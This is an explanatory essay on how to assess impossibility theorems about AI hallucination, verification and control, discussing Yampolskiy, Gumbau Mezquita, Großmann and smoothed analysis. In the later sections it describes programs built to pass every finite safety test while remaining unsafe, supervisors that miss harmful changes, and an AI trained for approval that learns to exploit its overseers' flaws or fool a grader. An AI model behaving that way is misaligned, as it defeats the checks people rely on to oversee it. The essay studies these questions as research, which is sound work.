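# How to judge impossibility arguments about AI error and alignment

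## What an impossibility argument is made of

An impossibility argument is an argument that no system, method or agent of a stated kind can meet a stated requirement. In mathematics, for example, Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that straightedge and compass cannot trisect every angle, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Physicists call such results no-go theorems. Some limits involve both physics and computing, such as Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the heat released by erasing a bit. Researchers have now published many impossibility arguments about AI. Their topics include hallucination (plausible but false statements by a language model), verification (establishing by proof or exhaustive check, rather than by sampling, that a system has a property) and corrigibility (an agent's disposition to accept,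 and not undermine, shutdown and correction by its overseers).

A researcher who reads that her problem in AI error or alignment faces a fundamental limit has to decide whether to drop the project, aim at something weaker or carry on as before. The word "impossible" is little help, because impossibility results differ widely in what they imply for research. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) concludes that there are "no computational escape routes". It lists constitutional AI (training a model to follow written principles), debate between AI systems, interpretability research and automated safety verification among the approaches ruled out by its theorems, which, taken at face value, should end several research programmes. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no checkable set of rules can pass every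 safe program and no unsafe one. But he denies outright that deployed agents must therefore fail, or that screening programs is hopeless, so his paper, taken at face value, should not end any research programme.

### Four parts that can fail separately

To decide how far to believe an impossibility argument, it helps to separate its four parts. The definitions fix what the formal terms mean. The premises are the assumptions the proof needs, including any hidden in the definitions. The derivation is the chain of steps from the definitions and premises to the theorem. The bridge claim is the claim that the theorem's formal terms stand for the real things people care about. If the derivation contains an error, the theorem is unproved. If the fault is in another part, the theorem may be true but not apply to the researcher's problem.

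In *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?* (2009), the computer scientist Richard Lipton recalls a paper from the early 1900s (he had lost the citation) that claimed to prove no chemical rocket could reach orbit. Its physics was correct and its estimate of the energy in the fuel was reasonable. But it tacitly assumed that the rocket's mass stays constant, when a rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel.

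Definitions can do the same damage and be harder to notice. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, gives the example of a theorem that Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967. Physicists had hoped to merge the symmetries of space and time with the "internal" symmetries that relate one kind of particle to another. The theorem seemed to rule out all but a trivial merger, and work on the question largely stopped. Within a few years, three groups achieved the merger, now called supersymmetry, without challenging any of the theorem's five explicit conditions. Coleman and Mandula had assumed, as part of what they meant by a symmetry, that symmetries form a particular algebraic structure called a Lie algebra, and the three groups used a more general structure. None of the groups' original papers mentioned the theorem.

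Dardashti concludes that a no-go theorem is a contradiction among several elements and does not itself determine which of them to give up. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines the term in nearly the same way, as a proof that certain assumptions are jointly incompatible with a theory's predictions, so at least one assumption must be given up.

Bridge claims cause the longest disputes. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists took to exclude any deeper theory of "hidden variables" beneath quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected within a few years, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1966 John Bell complained that "the formal proof of von Neumann does not justify his informal conclusion", and in 2010 Jeffrey Bub argued that Bell had misunderstood what von Neumann was claiming. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*,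 argues that Bell's own theorem becomes a no-go theorem only once someone specifies the question it is meant to answer. Some results that are striking when the question is what the world is like don't rule out engineers building a classical machine that reproduces quantum statistics.

The 2025 paper on universal approximators depends on a bridge of this sort. It argues that constitutional AI is impossible because following a complex constitution requires universal approximation. In the usual mathematical sense, universal approximation (the ability to imitate any continuous function as closely as one likes) is a property of a family of networks with no limit on their size, not of any single trained network. A researcher could accept the whole proof and still want an argument that following a complex constitution requires universal approximation.

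### A worked example: compressing files

Lossless compression is a simple example with all four parts. A file is a string of bits. A lossless compressor is a program that turns each file into another file from which a matching decompressor recovers the original exactly. The theorem is that no lossless compressor shortens every file.

The proof is by counting. There are 2^n files of exactly n bits. The number of shorter files is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1, where the leading 1 counts the empty file. For n = 3, there are eight files and only seven shorter ones: the empty file, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. If a compressor shortened all eight, two of them would have to share an output, and the decompressor could not restore both. So at every length, at least one file does not get shorter.

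The order of "every" and "some" matters in an impossibility argument. The theorem is that for every compressor there is some file that it fails to shorten. It doesn't follow that there is some file that every compressor fails to shorten, and for files longer than one bit this is false. Given any such file, a compressor can swap it with the one-bit file 0 and leave all other files unchanged. This compressor is lossless and shortens the chosen file to one bit. The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Even if every model errs on some question, there may be no single question that all models get wrong.

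The counting also shows that most files can't be compressed by much. Shortening a file of n bits by at least k bits requires an output of at most n − k bits. There are fewer than 2^(n−k+1) such outputs, so fewer than one file in 2^(k−1) can shrink that far. For a saving of one byte or more (k = 8), that is fewer than one file in 128. Averaged over all files of n bits, the best possible compressor saves less than two bits.

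This would make compression useless if people stored files drawn at random from all possible files. But they store text, which repeats words, and pictures, in which neighbouring points tend to have similar colours. A compressor shortens files with that kind of regularity and makes some others slightly longer. The definitions, premises and derivation are all sound, but the argument fails when it moves from "most files" in the theorem to most files on anyone's disk.

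Engineers work around the bound by dropping the requirement that every file should shrink, which achieves the practical goal while the theorem stays true. They can also drop the requirement of exact recovery, as lossy formats for photographs and music do, but the copy is then only approximately right.

Claude Shannon's source coding theorem does limit what designers of lossless codes can achieve. It starts from the probabilities with which a source produces its symbols, treating each symbol as an independent draw. It implies that no lossless code can, on average, use fewer bits per symbol than the source's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the source is. This is also an impossibility result, but its premises resemble the designer's actual task, so a designer who is already close to the limit has good reason to stop looking for savings.

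### Undecidable, intractable and merely rare

A type of question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Turing's halting problem is the standard example. Suppose a program D could always determine, given a program's number and an input, whether that program halts on that input. Then someone could write a program G that takes a number n and runs D to find out whether program n halts on input n. G loops forever if D outputs yes and halts if D outputs no. G also has a number, and when given that number as input, G halts exactly when D outputs that it doesn't, so D is wrong about G. Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to nearly every question about what programs do.

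The halting proof does not show that any particular program is impossible to analyse. Lipton points out that a program whose only loops have fixed bounds must stop, and that programmers mostly write code that is easily seen to halt. The proof also rests on an idealisation, a premise that theorists adopt to make a proof possible even though everyone knows it is false of real systems. Here the premise is that the computer has unlimited time and memory.

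Without the idealisation the question becomes decidable, but it may still be intractable, meaning that it is solvable in principle but needs resources that grow too fast with the size of the problem. Pérez-Acle gives an example in which every program is limited to T steps. A checker can then settle any question about a program's behaviour within that limit by running it to the end. But a checker that is always right must spend essentially all T steps on some program, so each extra digit in T multiplies the work by ten. In his experiments, the program that forces this was a few hundred characters long, however large T was.

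Theorists normally use "undecidable" and "intractable" to describe the worst case, which is the hardest input or system in a class, however rare it is in use. An average-case claim must also assume a probability for each input, and the compression example shows how much the conclusion can depend on the probabilities chosen.

Pérez-Acle measured the gap for one such choice. He generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent performed a forbidden operation, and tested them by running each for a fixed number of steps. At eight steps, the test wrongly passed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs in the longest group, which had 24 instructions. At 128 steps or more, it missed none. He also wrote programs designed to defeat particular checkers. On these, every checker that did less than run the program for its full budget failed, at every budget he tried. He concludes that the obstruction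 is "adversarial, not typical". As he more or less grants, random strings of instructions are a poor sample of the code that an AI assistant writes, so the figures show that the gap can be wide, but not how wide it is for any deployed system.

Even if failures are rare, that may not be reassuring. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (adamShimi, 2022), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that strong optimisation makes improbable states of the world probable. The average behaviour of current systems would then be a bad guide to that of more capable ones. The post gives a reason to distrust averages but doesn't estimate how large the shift would be. Its argument also applies to some cases more than others. People don't choose holiday photographs to make a compressor fail, but an agent that gains by passing a safety check may well search for an input that the check gets wrong. A worst-case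 theorem deserves more weight when such an agent is involved.

### Five kinds of AI impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts the theorems that bear on AI by what makes the task impossible. It traces most of them to a mismatch of size, as when a finite method has to cover an infinite range of cases. The compression theorem is one of the simplest examples, since there are 2^n files of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter files to compress them into.

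| Kind | What stands in the way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Proof and computation do not reach every truth | The halting problem |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Behaviour alone does not reveal an agent's preferences, since many combinations of preferences and planning methods fit it |
| Induction | Many models fit the same finite experience | The "no free lunch" theorems: averaged evenly over all problems, every learning algorithm does equally well |
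| Tradeoffs | No option is best on every criterion | Arrow's theorem: no voting rule has every property on a short list of desirable ones |
| Intractability | Memory or computing power runs out | Shallow neural networks can need exponentially many parameters to match deep ones |

Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that some of the theorems are too specific to be very useful and that others rest on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply. The clearest examples in their catalogue are the entries closest to AI safety. They list as unproven the claim that advanced AI cannot explain its decisions, and note that it treats an explanation as a proof. They also list as unproven the claim that people cannot switch off an intelligent agent, because the results hold only under limited assumptions. They attach the remark "under degenerate conditions" to Yampolskiy's own argument that AI is uncontrollable.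 That argument concerns perfect control by literal command, and they observe that it would apply equally to controlling another person, or oneself. This makes it hard to draw any lesson from it about AI in particular.

The survey treats the deductive theorems as the most damaging, but even these rule out only 100 per cent guarantees. Probabilistic guarantees are still attainable, although the survey leaves open how high a probability would be enough.

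### What a proof checker settles

Computers can now check the derivation. Lean, a proof checker that many mathematicians use, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and definitions. AI systems write Lean proofs, including proofs of major theorems. Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, records several from 2026. OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an external force, can break down in finite time, which establishes two of the four alternatives in the official statement of a Millennium Prize problem. The Lean version of this proof uses the collection's statement of the problem almost unchanged. Another system, AlphaProof Nexus, settled nine of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind.

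Checking can also catch errors that people miss. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof that relied on a rule that was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs but did not. The authors noticed the error only after Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, had completed a formal proof. Puzzled that it had succeeded, they translated the formal proof back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty rule with one that works.

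A machine-checked proof leaves only remote doubts about the derivation. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists what a user must still trust after the strictest test, such as the soundness of Lean's logic and the absence of a bug shared by all the independent checkers. The manual also explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives the example of a complicated formula that someone names TheRiemannHypothesis but that is not the Riemann hypothesis.

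Such mismatches are common even among specialists. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 statements that did not capture the intended mathematics. An audit of one set of 100 statements found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven changed the meaning slightly, four were unprovable as written, and three were weaker than the intended claim. Sometimes the informal problem is itself vague. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Aristotle's proof settled one version of such a problem, and at first it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version.

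Formalisation can expose a hidden premise, but a reader still has to object to it. Formalising the rocket proof in Lean would have meant stating constant mass as a hypothesis or building it into the definition of a rocket, and either way a reader could have found it. Coleman and Mandula's assumption that symmetries form Lie algebras would also have been visible, in the definition of a symmetry, but physicists in 1967 would probably have accepted it.

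As AI systems make derivations easier to produce and check, a fault in a new impossibility argument becomes more likely to lie in its definitions, its premises or its bridge claim. Such faults are harder to spot in arguments about AI than in pure mathematics, where there is usually an accepted statement to compare with the formal one. For example, theorems about hallucination define the word in different ways. Lean could certify all of them without showing whether any of the definitions matches the false statements that users encounter. Showing that takes evidence about models and how people use them.

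## The view that the limits are real and should change what is built

Some researchers hold that further work will never make the most advanced AI reliably safe, and that people should decide what to build with that in mind. The best known is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who co-wrote the 2021 survey of impossibility results. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared a controlled superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that its builders would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, however much the AI improves itself and whoever tries to misuse it. Yampolskiy has put the chance that AI causes human extinction above 99 per cent. He told the podcast that this figure reflects his belief that control is impossible and isn't a measurement.

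### Unverifiable and uncontrollable

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that a proof deserves only as much trust as its checker. Another checker can examine the first, but the chain never reaches one that needs no checking. In practice it usually stops at a human, whose reasoning nobody can verify. More checking makes an error less likely but doesn't rule it out. Yampolskiy includes software as a special case, so the same holds for a proof that an AI is safe. On its own, this argument is a weak reason for alarm, because it applies equally to every theorem in mathematics, where the remaining doubt can be very small.

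Yampolskiy's argument about control is more ambitious. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes four ways in which a self-driving car might respond to the order "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good. People decide less as the car does more to protect them from their own bad orders. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both".

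He also offers a paradox about explicit control. An AI ordered to disobey can't comply, since obeying the order means disobeying it. He and Brcic later observed in a survey that the paradox applies equally to people. In the interview he accepted the comparison and said that nobody has ever made a safe human either. But people have roughly equal power, so a group can restrain one who turns dangerous, and he expects this to fail against something vastly more intelligent. This argument is better than the paradox, but it rests on a forecast about capabilities rather than a proof.

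Yampolskiy accepts that researchers can make AI safer, and that some balance between control and autonomy could bring large benefits at limited risk. He rejects "safer" as a goal only because he thinks partial safety is worthless when extinction is possible.

### An argument from selection

*The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as learning machinery that can maintain and reproduce its own parts without people. To keep its effects on the world within safe bounds, an AGI would have to detect and model those effects, simulate what follows, compare the outcome with some standard and correct it. Each step misses something, and the omissions compound. The essay admits that all control is incomplete, so the question is whether people can have more control than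 they need.

Its answer is "substrate-needs convergence", an idea that the author credits to the systems theorist Forrest Landry. Some parts of the machinery will happen to change their surroundings in ways that lead to more such parts. These will become more common, as in natural selection, whether or not the system has any goal that favours them. Machines and people need different conditions. Melting silicon to make chips takes more than 1,400 °C, for example, while human bodies need something near room temperature. Landry estimates that such selection would destroy the ecosystem in under 500 years.

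One commenter found the scenario plausible but not logically necessary, since machines could move elsewhere in the solar system or live in symbiosis with biological life. The author replied that the objection was about what machines would decide to do, whereas selection acts on side effects that nobody plans or tracks. The reply explains the mechanism but doesn't show that deliberate correction must always lose to selection, which the conclusion requires. The essay leaves out its formal reasoning for brevity.

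### The complaint about the field

Both writers think alignment researchers have skipped the step of checking whether their problem can be solved. According to Yampolskiy, computer scientists normally make sure a problem doesn't belong to a known unsolvable class before they spend money on it, yet nobody has shown that the control problem is solvable even in principle. *The Control Problem* suggests that funders who have bet tens of millions of dollars on finding a solution should hedge by spending a few million on research into whether none exists. Its author adds that insiders have historically taken years to accept impossibility results that conflict with their field's aims. Landry's supporters also complain that safety researchers skim his arguments and judge them by how believable the conclusion sounds.

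The complaint is partly fair, but it doesn't apply to everyone. Yampolskiy's paper quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, on what an impossibility proof would have to say. Yudkowsky also warned that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind, including human minds, some of which are nice. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solvable within ten years or provably impossible, so early failures are weak evidence. He thought an impossibility proof would be useful because it would help people agree not to build dangerous systems. Neither offered the proof of solvability that Yampolskiy asks for, but engineers seldom have such a proof in advance, and people attempted heavier-than-air flight before anyone had proved it possible.

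### Three escapes that Gumbau Mezquita tries to close

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) presents the most systematic version of this view in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He first uses Rice's theorem and Trakhtenbrot's theorem, a related result about finite structures, to argue that no algorithm can certify all AI systems that don't change. He then argues that every attempt to avoid this obstacle runs into it again.

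An AI that a developer has certified as safe might later rewrite its own code. Gumbau Mezquita models the rewriting as a fixed rule that turns every program into a successor, and proves that no algorithm can tell in advance, for every program, whether the successor will have the same safety status. He assumes that the rule's effect depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, so keeping the same status is a property of the program's behavior. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide such a property for every program if some programs have it and others lack it. A program that never outputs anything keeps its status, because he counts it as unsafe both before and after the rewrite. He also assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that program does not keep its status. The proof further assumes unlimited memory and time.

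He concludes that even a developer who knows that the present version is safe has no algorithm for telling whether the next one will be. This is true for some rules, but it doesn't follow from his conditions. A rule that replaces every program with the same unsafe program meets all of them, and anyone can predict that a safe program's successor will be unsafe. In that case, no algorithm can determine whether the original program was safe. The conclusion does hold if a rule makes a program unsafe only when that program would ever output a certain harmless word. Predicting the change then means predicting whether the word will appear, which is as hard as the halting problem.

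A developer might instead use a second AI to supervise the first. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this as "scalable oversight", a set of proposals in which weaker or comparable systems help to oversee stronger ones. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system can examine only part of its behaviour and will miss a harmful change elsewhere. He also argues that a supervisor able to represent everything the system does must itself be a general AI, so it needs a supervisor too, and any finite chain ends with one that nobody has certified. This is a formal version of Yampolskiy's regress. It assumes that every supervisor also rewrites itself, but Gumbau Mezquita defends only the weaker claim that a supervisor must be able to run any computation. A program can do that without altering its own code. If the developer freezes the supervisor, the argument about self-modification no longer applies to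 it, though the limits on certifying fixed programs still do.

The last escape is to replace exact proof with testing. Suppose testers try inputs 0 to t on version t of a system. A program that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all later ones passes every test, and its successor can do the same with the next set, so every version can score 100 per cent and still be unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita proves that such a sequence exists for any checker that judges programs by behaviour alone, tests finitely many inputs and passes whatever behaves well on them. The proof builds the bad programs with full knowledge of which inputs the checker will test, and he doesn't claim that such a sequence is likely to arise by accident.

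Testers can defeat this construction by drawing their inputs at random once the program can no longer change. A program that misbehaves on one input in a thousand would pass all of 5,000 random tests less than 1 per cent of the time. But the test inputs have to resemble those the program will receive in use, and no number of passes shows that the failure rate is zero.

### Allowing only changes that come with a proof

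One reply to the argument about self-modification is to let the system rewrite itself only when it supplies a proof that the new version is safe and a small, fixed program verifies that proof. The checker doesn't have to decide whether every possible change is safe, because it rejects any change that lacks a proof. If the first version is safe and every accepted proof is correct, every later version is safe too. Yampolskiy himself wrote that each generation of a self-improving system should ideally produce a proof of its safety for outsiders to examine.

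Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and a simpler one, in which the system may make only a small, fixed set of changes. He accepts that his theorem may not apply to a system restricted in this way, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. He is more doubtful about requiring proofs, because the system must halt while the checker works and forgo safe changes whose proofs are too complex. He also says that the repeated checks come with no general guarantee. That is right if he means that a useful change may never be proved safe, but it doesn't make the accepted changes unsafe.

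The reply also requires someone to define safety in terms that a proof can use. The system must not be able to change its own checker, because trying to justify a replacement could run into Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. Gumbau Mezquita would say that this supports his point, because a system restricted in this way is no longer fully general. A developer who is satisfied with the restricted system can agree with him and still build it.

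### Why rare failures may still matter

Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, cites many of the same computational limits, but his most practical argument doesn't depend on them. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), he argues that even a very low failure rate produces many failures when people use a system often enough. If a system fails seriously once in a million uses and people use it a billion times a day, there will be a thousand serious failures a day. A tenfold improvement would reduce that to a hundred, but a tenfold increase in use would bring it back to a thousand.

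If a single failure of some kind would be a catastrophe, even much lower failure rates are worrying. At one failure per trillion uses, the same billion uses a day would lead to about a 31 per cent chance of at least one failure within a year, assuming failures are independent.

Großmann uses the point about scale to argue against the view that approximate alignment is good enough. He agrees that many applications don't need perfect behaviour, but argues that rare failures accumulate and that one failure can spread if an AI copies itself or influences other systems. He adds that the failure rate may not stay low, because competition may favour systems whose departures from their intended behaviour help them persist.

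The arithmetic shows that we can't call a failure rate acceptable without saying how often people will use the system, because the acceptable rate falls as use grows. It doesn't show how much harm the failures do. A thousand bad recipes a day would be a nuisance, while a thousand break-ins to hospital computers would be an emergency, and much depends on whether people notice in time to repair the damage.

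He concedes that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, for instance by limiting an agent to approved actions. He also says that worst-case theorems don't make every restricted system hard to verify. He claims that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended use, and such a guarantee has to cover rare cases too. Yampolskiy makes a similar concession, calling a simple noughts-and-crosses program fully controllable and safe.

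### Ban it, or stop waiting

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody should ever build general superintelligence. He told The Great Simplification that the ban must be permanent, not just a pause, and that the United States and China should press the leading laboratories to stop together. Under his proposal, people could keep narrow tools, such as a system that only predicts how proteins fold. *The Control Problem* similarly argues, based on the precautionary principle, that people should never get close to building AGI.

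Großmann also denies that a general guarantee is available, but draws almost the opposite lesson. He criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants AI development to stop until someone solves alignment, for treating alignment as a problem with a final solution. He argues that waiting for a solution that may never come delays measures that are already needed. He would invest in institutions that can absorb harm from AI. They would monitor its effects after release, keep reassessing which uses to restrict, and hold whoever deploys an agent responsible for what it does. He thinks this work would be necessary even if every AI were aligned, because individually harmless acts can add up. For example, AI-written comments on a proposed regulation do no damage one at a time, but enough of them can overwhelm an office that expected to read letters from people.

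The two policies differ because Yampolskiy and Großmann expect different kinds of failure. Yampolskiy has in mind a system whose first serious failure could be the last, in which case resilient institutions would come too late. Großmann is mostly concerned with harms that build up while society still has time to notice and adapt. None of the theorems establishes which kind of failure to expect.

Some of the policies also depend on the impossibility claim more than others. Monitoring and clear responsibility would be worth having even if alignment were solvable. A permanent ban is harder to justify without the claim, because someone who thought the problem was merely unsolved could instead support a pause until researchers solved it.

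## The view that the theorems describe idealised systems

Other researchers accept many of the proofs but doubt they matter much for the systems people build. In their view, the theorems concern machines with unlimited memory, performance on every possible input, or agents of a special kind. Gumbau Mezquita's proof about self-modification, for instance, is about machines without memory limits. Suzuki and colleagues argue that hallucinations can be negligibly rare even if some are unavoidable, and the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that theorems about power-seeking in idealised agents show much about real ones.

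The view rests on two arguments. One is that proving a theorem doesn't establish its premises, which need evidence of their own. The other is that a failure that must exist somewhere may be too rare to matter.

### Evidence for the premises

A valid proof shows that its conclusion is true if its premises are. Someone who finds the conclusion hard to believe can accept that the proof is valid and reject a premise. The proof therefore supports the conclusion only as strongly as the evidence supports all the premises together. If an argument needs five independent premises and each is 90 per cent likely, the chance that all five hold is 59 per cent. If any premise is false, the conclusion might still be true for another reason, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

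This is easy to check in *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), which lists its premises. The paper argues that safe, highly capable AI faces five mathematical barriers. One premise is that an agent counts as safe only if someone has proved that it will cause no catastrophe on any possible input. That is a choice about how to define "safe", and not everyone accepts it. A commenter on *AI Alignment*, a forum post arguing that the problem is impossible to solve, replied that people have never waited for such proof and will settle for "good-enough roughly estimated odds of success".

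Yao also assumes that the error rate society can tolerate approaches zero as AI becomes more capable, and presents this as a theorem derived from the assumption that tolerance for catastrophe keeps falling. But a quantity can keep falling without approaching zero, as 1 + 1/C does when C grows. To rule this out, the proof sketch lets the possible damage grow without limit. However, the risk curve Yao borrows for this step measures damage in deaths, which cannot exceed the number of people alive. With that limit, the tolerable risk on the curve is tiny but stays above zero. Another of Yao's theorems is meant to extend the barriers to small error rates "under general conditions", so anyone who relies on it needs evidence that those conditions hold for real systems.

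Sometimes a premise turns out to be false. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. Theorists then proved that many other problems are hard if the hypothesis is true. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss 2026) reports that models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The theorems that assume it are still true, but they no longer give any reason to believe that those other problems are hard.

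The refutation has no immediate practical use either. Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, adds that the result does not give a practical shortcut for every difficult problem.

### The simplex method

A proof that a system must fail on some input does not establish how often it will fail. The rate could be one in ten or one in 10^30. At the lower rate, even a billion uses a day for a century would leave less than one chance in 10^16 of a single failure, so the failure would not be a practical concern, despite Großmann's point about scale.

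The best-studied example of such a gap is the simplex method for linear programming. A linear program is a problem of finding the quantities that maximise a linear total within fixed linear limits. A factory might use one to decide how many chairs and tables to make from a limited supply of wood and labour. The possible plans form a shape with flat faces, and if there is a best plan, there is one at a corner. The simplex method starts at a corner and keeps moving along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. When several edges lead to better corners, a "pivot rule" determines which one to follow.

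A bad case is easy to build. Suppose the aim is to make z as large as possible, where:

- x lies between 0 and 1
- y lies between x/4 and 1 − x/4
- z lies between y/4 and 1 − y/4

These limits describe a slightly squashed cube with eight corners. The method starts at the corner where all three quantities are 0, which a single edge connects to the best corner, where z = 1. But suppose the pivot rule changes x whenever that raises z, otherwise changes y if that does, and moves directly along z only when neither works. The method then visits all eight corners, with z rising from 0 through 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16 and 15/16 to 1.

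Each extra quantity doubles the number of corners. With 50 quantities there are about 10^15, and a computer taking a million steps a second would need about 36 years to visit them all. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built distorted cubes on which the simplex method's original pivot rule visits every corner. According to *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025), researchers have since found inputs that require exponentially many steps for almost every major pivot rule. Yet industry uses the method every day, and in practice the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

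In the 1970s and 1980s, theorists tried to explain this by studying random linear programs, on which the method does well. But real linear programs have recognisable structure and random ones do not. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined the two approaches. They let an adversary choose the worst input, add a small random error to its numbers, and average the running time over those errors. In symbols, the measure is

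max over A of E[T(A + σG)]

where A is the adversary's input, T is the running time, G is random noise from a bell curve and σ sets its size. As σ shrinks to zero, this becomes the worst case. When σ is large, the noise drowns the structure and the result is close to an ordinary average.

Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time when measured this way. Slight random changes remove the bad cases because those cases depend on very fine detail. In the 50-quantity version of the cube above, the first step raises the score by only about 3 × 10^−30, so an error of one part in a billion in the data is enough to change which corners are higher.

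Their first bound grew with the 86th power of the number of constraints, so it was far too loose to explain the method's speed. In 2009 Roman Vershynin reduced this dependence to a power of a logarithm. Bach and Huiberts later improved the dependence on σ and showed that the new dependence is close to the best possible for any simplex method. The explanation still assumes that the data are noisy, which is only partly true of industrial problems, where a product that uses no steel has an exact zero in the steel column.

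In November 2026 OpenAI proved a much stronger negative result by refuting the polynomial Hirsch conjecture (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). The conjecture was that the shortest route between any two corners never has more than a polynomial number of edges. Because it is false, no pivot rule can guarantee a polynomial number of steps.

In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts sees little practical relevance in this. The smallest counterexample from the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real software does not walk exactly from corner to corner as the theorem assumes. Among other things, it shifts the limits slightly, and she and her colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time. On the day of the refutation, OpenAI also published a different algorithm that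 solves every linear program in a polynomial number of arithmetic steps, however many digits its numbers have. So the theorem rules out a guarantee for one family of methods, but linear programs can still be solved efficiently in the worst case.

### Someone who looks for the worst case

In smoothed analysis, the adversary chooses an input before random noise is added to it. An attacker on a chatbot chooses every character of the final prompt, and it stays unchanged unless the developer deliberately adds noise. Without that noise, the rarity of harmful prompts among random prompts is little reassurance.

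*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes this as a difference between two kinds of research. Mainstream AI research tries to improve average performance, while alignment research has to limit the worst outcomes when some of the uncertainty is adversarial. Alignment research also has to give evidence that a harmful behaviour is absent, even when users, unfamiliar conditions or the AI itself might bring it out. The paper compares this with certifying aircraft electronics, which requires more than good average performance.

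Optimisation can have the same effect without any attacker. Suppose one in a million of a model's possible answers fools an automatic grader into marking it above every honest answer. Someone who reads a few hundred random answers will probably not see one. But a search that generates ten million answers and keeps the one with the highest mark will return one that fools the grader more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky raised this worry about training in a comment on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post about handing alignment research over to AI. He argued that an AI trained to win its overseers' approval may learn to exploit flaws in their judgement instead of giving good advice. Yao defends the worst-case premise on similar grounds, arguing that a misaligned optimiser would seek out edge cases.

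This is the best reply to the rarity argument, but it assumes that the search can succeed. A 128-bit secret key is one of about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, and a computer making a trillion guesses a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. Blind search is hopeless at those odds, so the attacker needs a shortcut, and cryptographers have more experience than anyone else in judging whether one exists.

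### Hardness that people rely on

A cipher with a few unbreakable keys and many weak ones would be useless, because software picks keys at random. Cryptographers therefore need problems that are hard on typical inputs, even for an opponent who may use any method. Occasionally they can prove a link between typical and worst cases. For certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that solving random instances is at least as hard as solving the worst instances of a related problem. The rarity argument would mostly fail against an AI theorem with such a link.

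For most ciphers in use, nobody has proved that breaking them is hard. People trust them because experts have tried to break them for years and failed. As Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Banks and governments therefore depend on an unproved claim about typical cases. A proof about the worst case, by contrast, may have no practical effect.

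The same statement, of 5 December 2026, shows how such trust can fail. While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer schemes designed to resist quantum computers. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the US National Security Agency had called for national security systems to move to such schemes immediately. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the methods that secure most online banking and web traffic, could be at risk.

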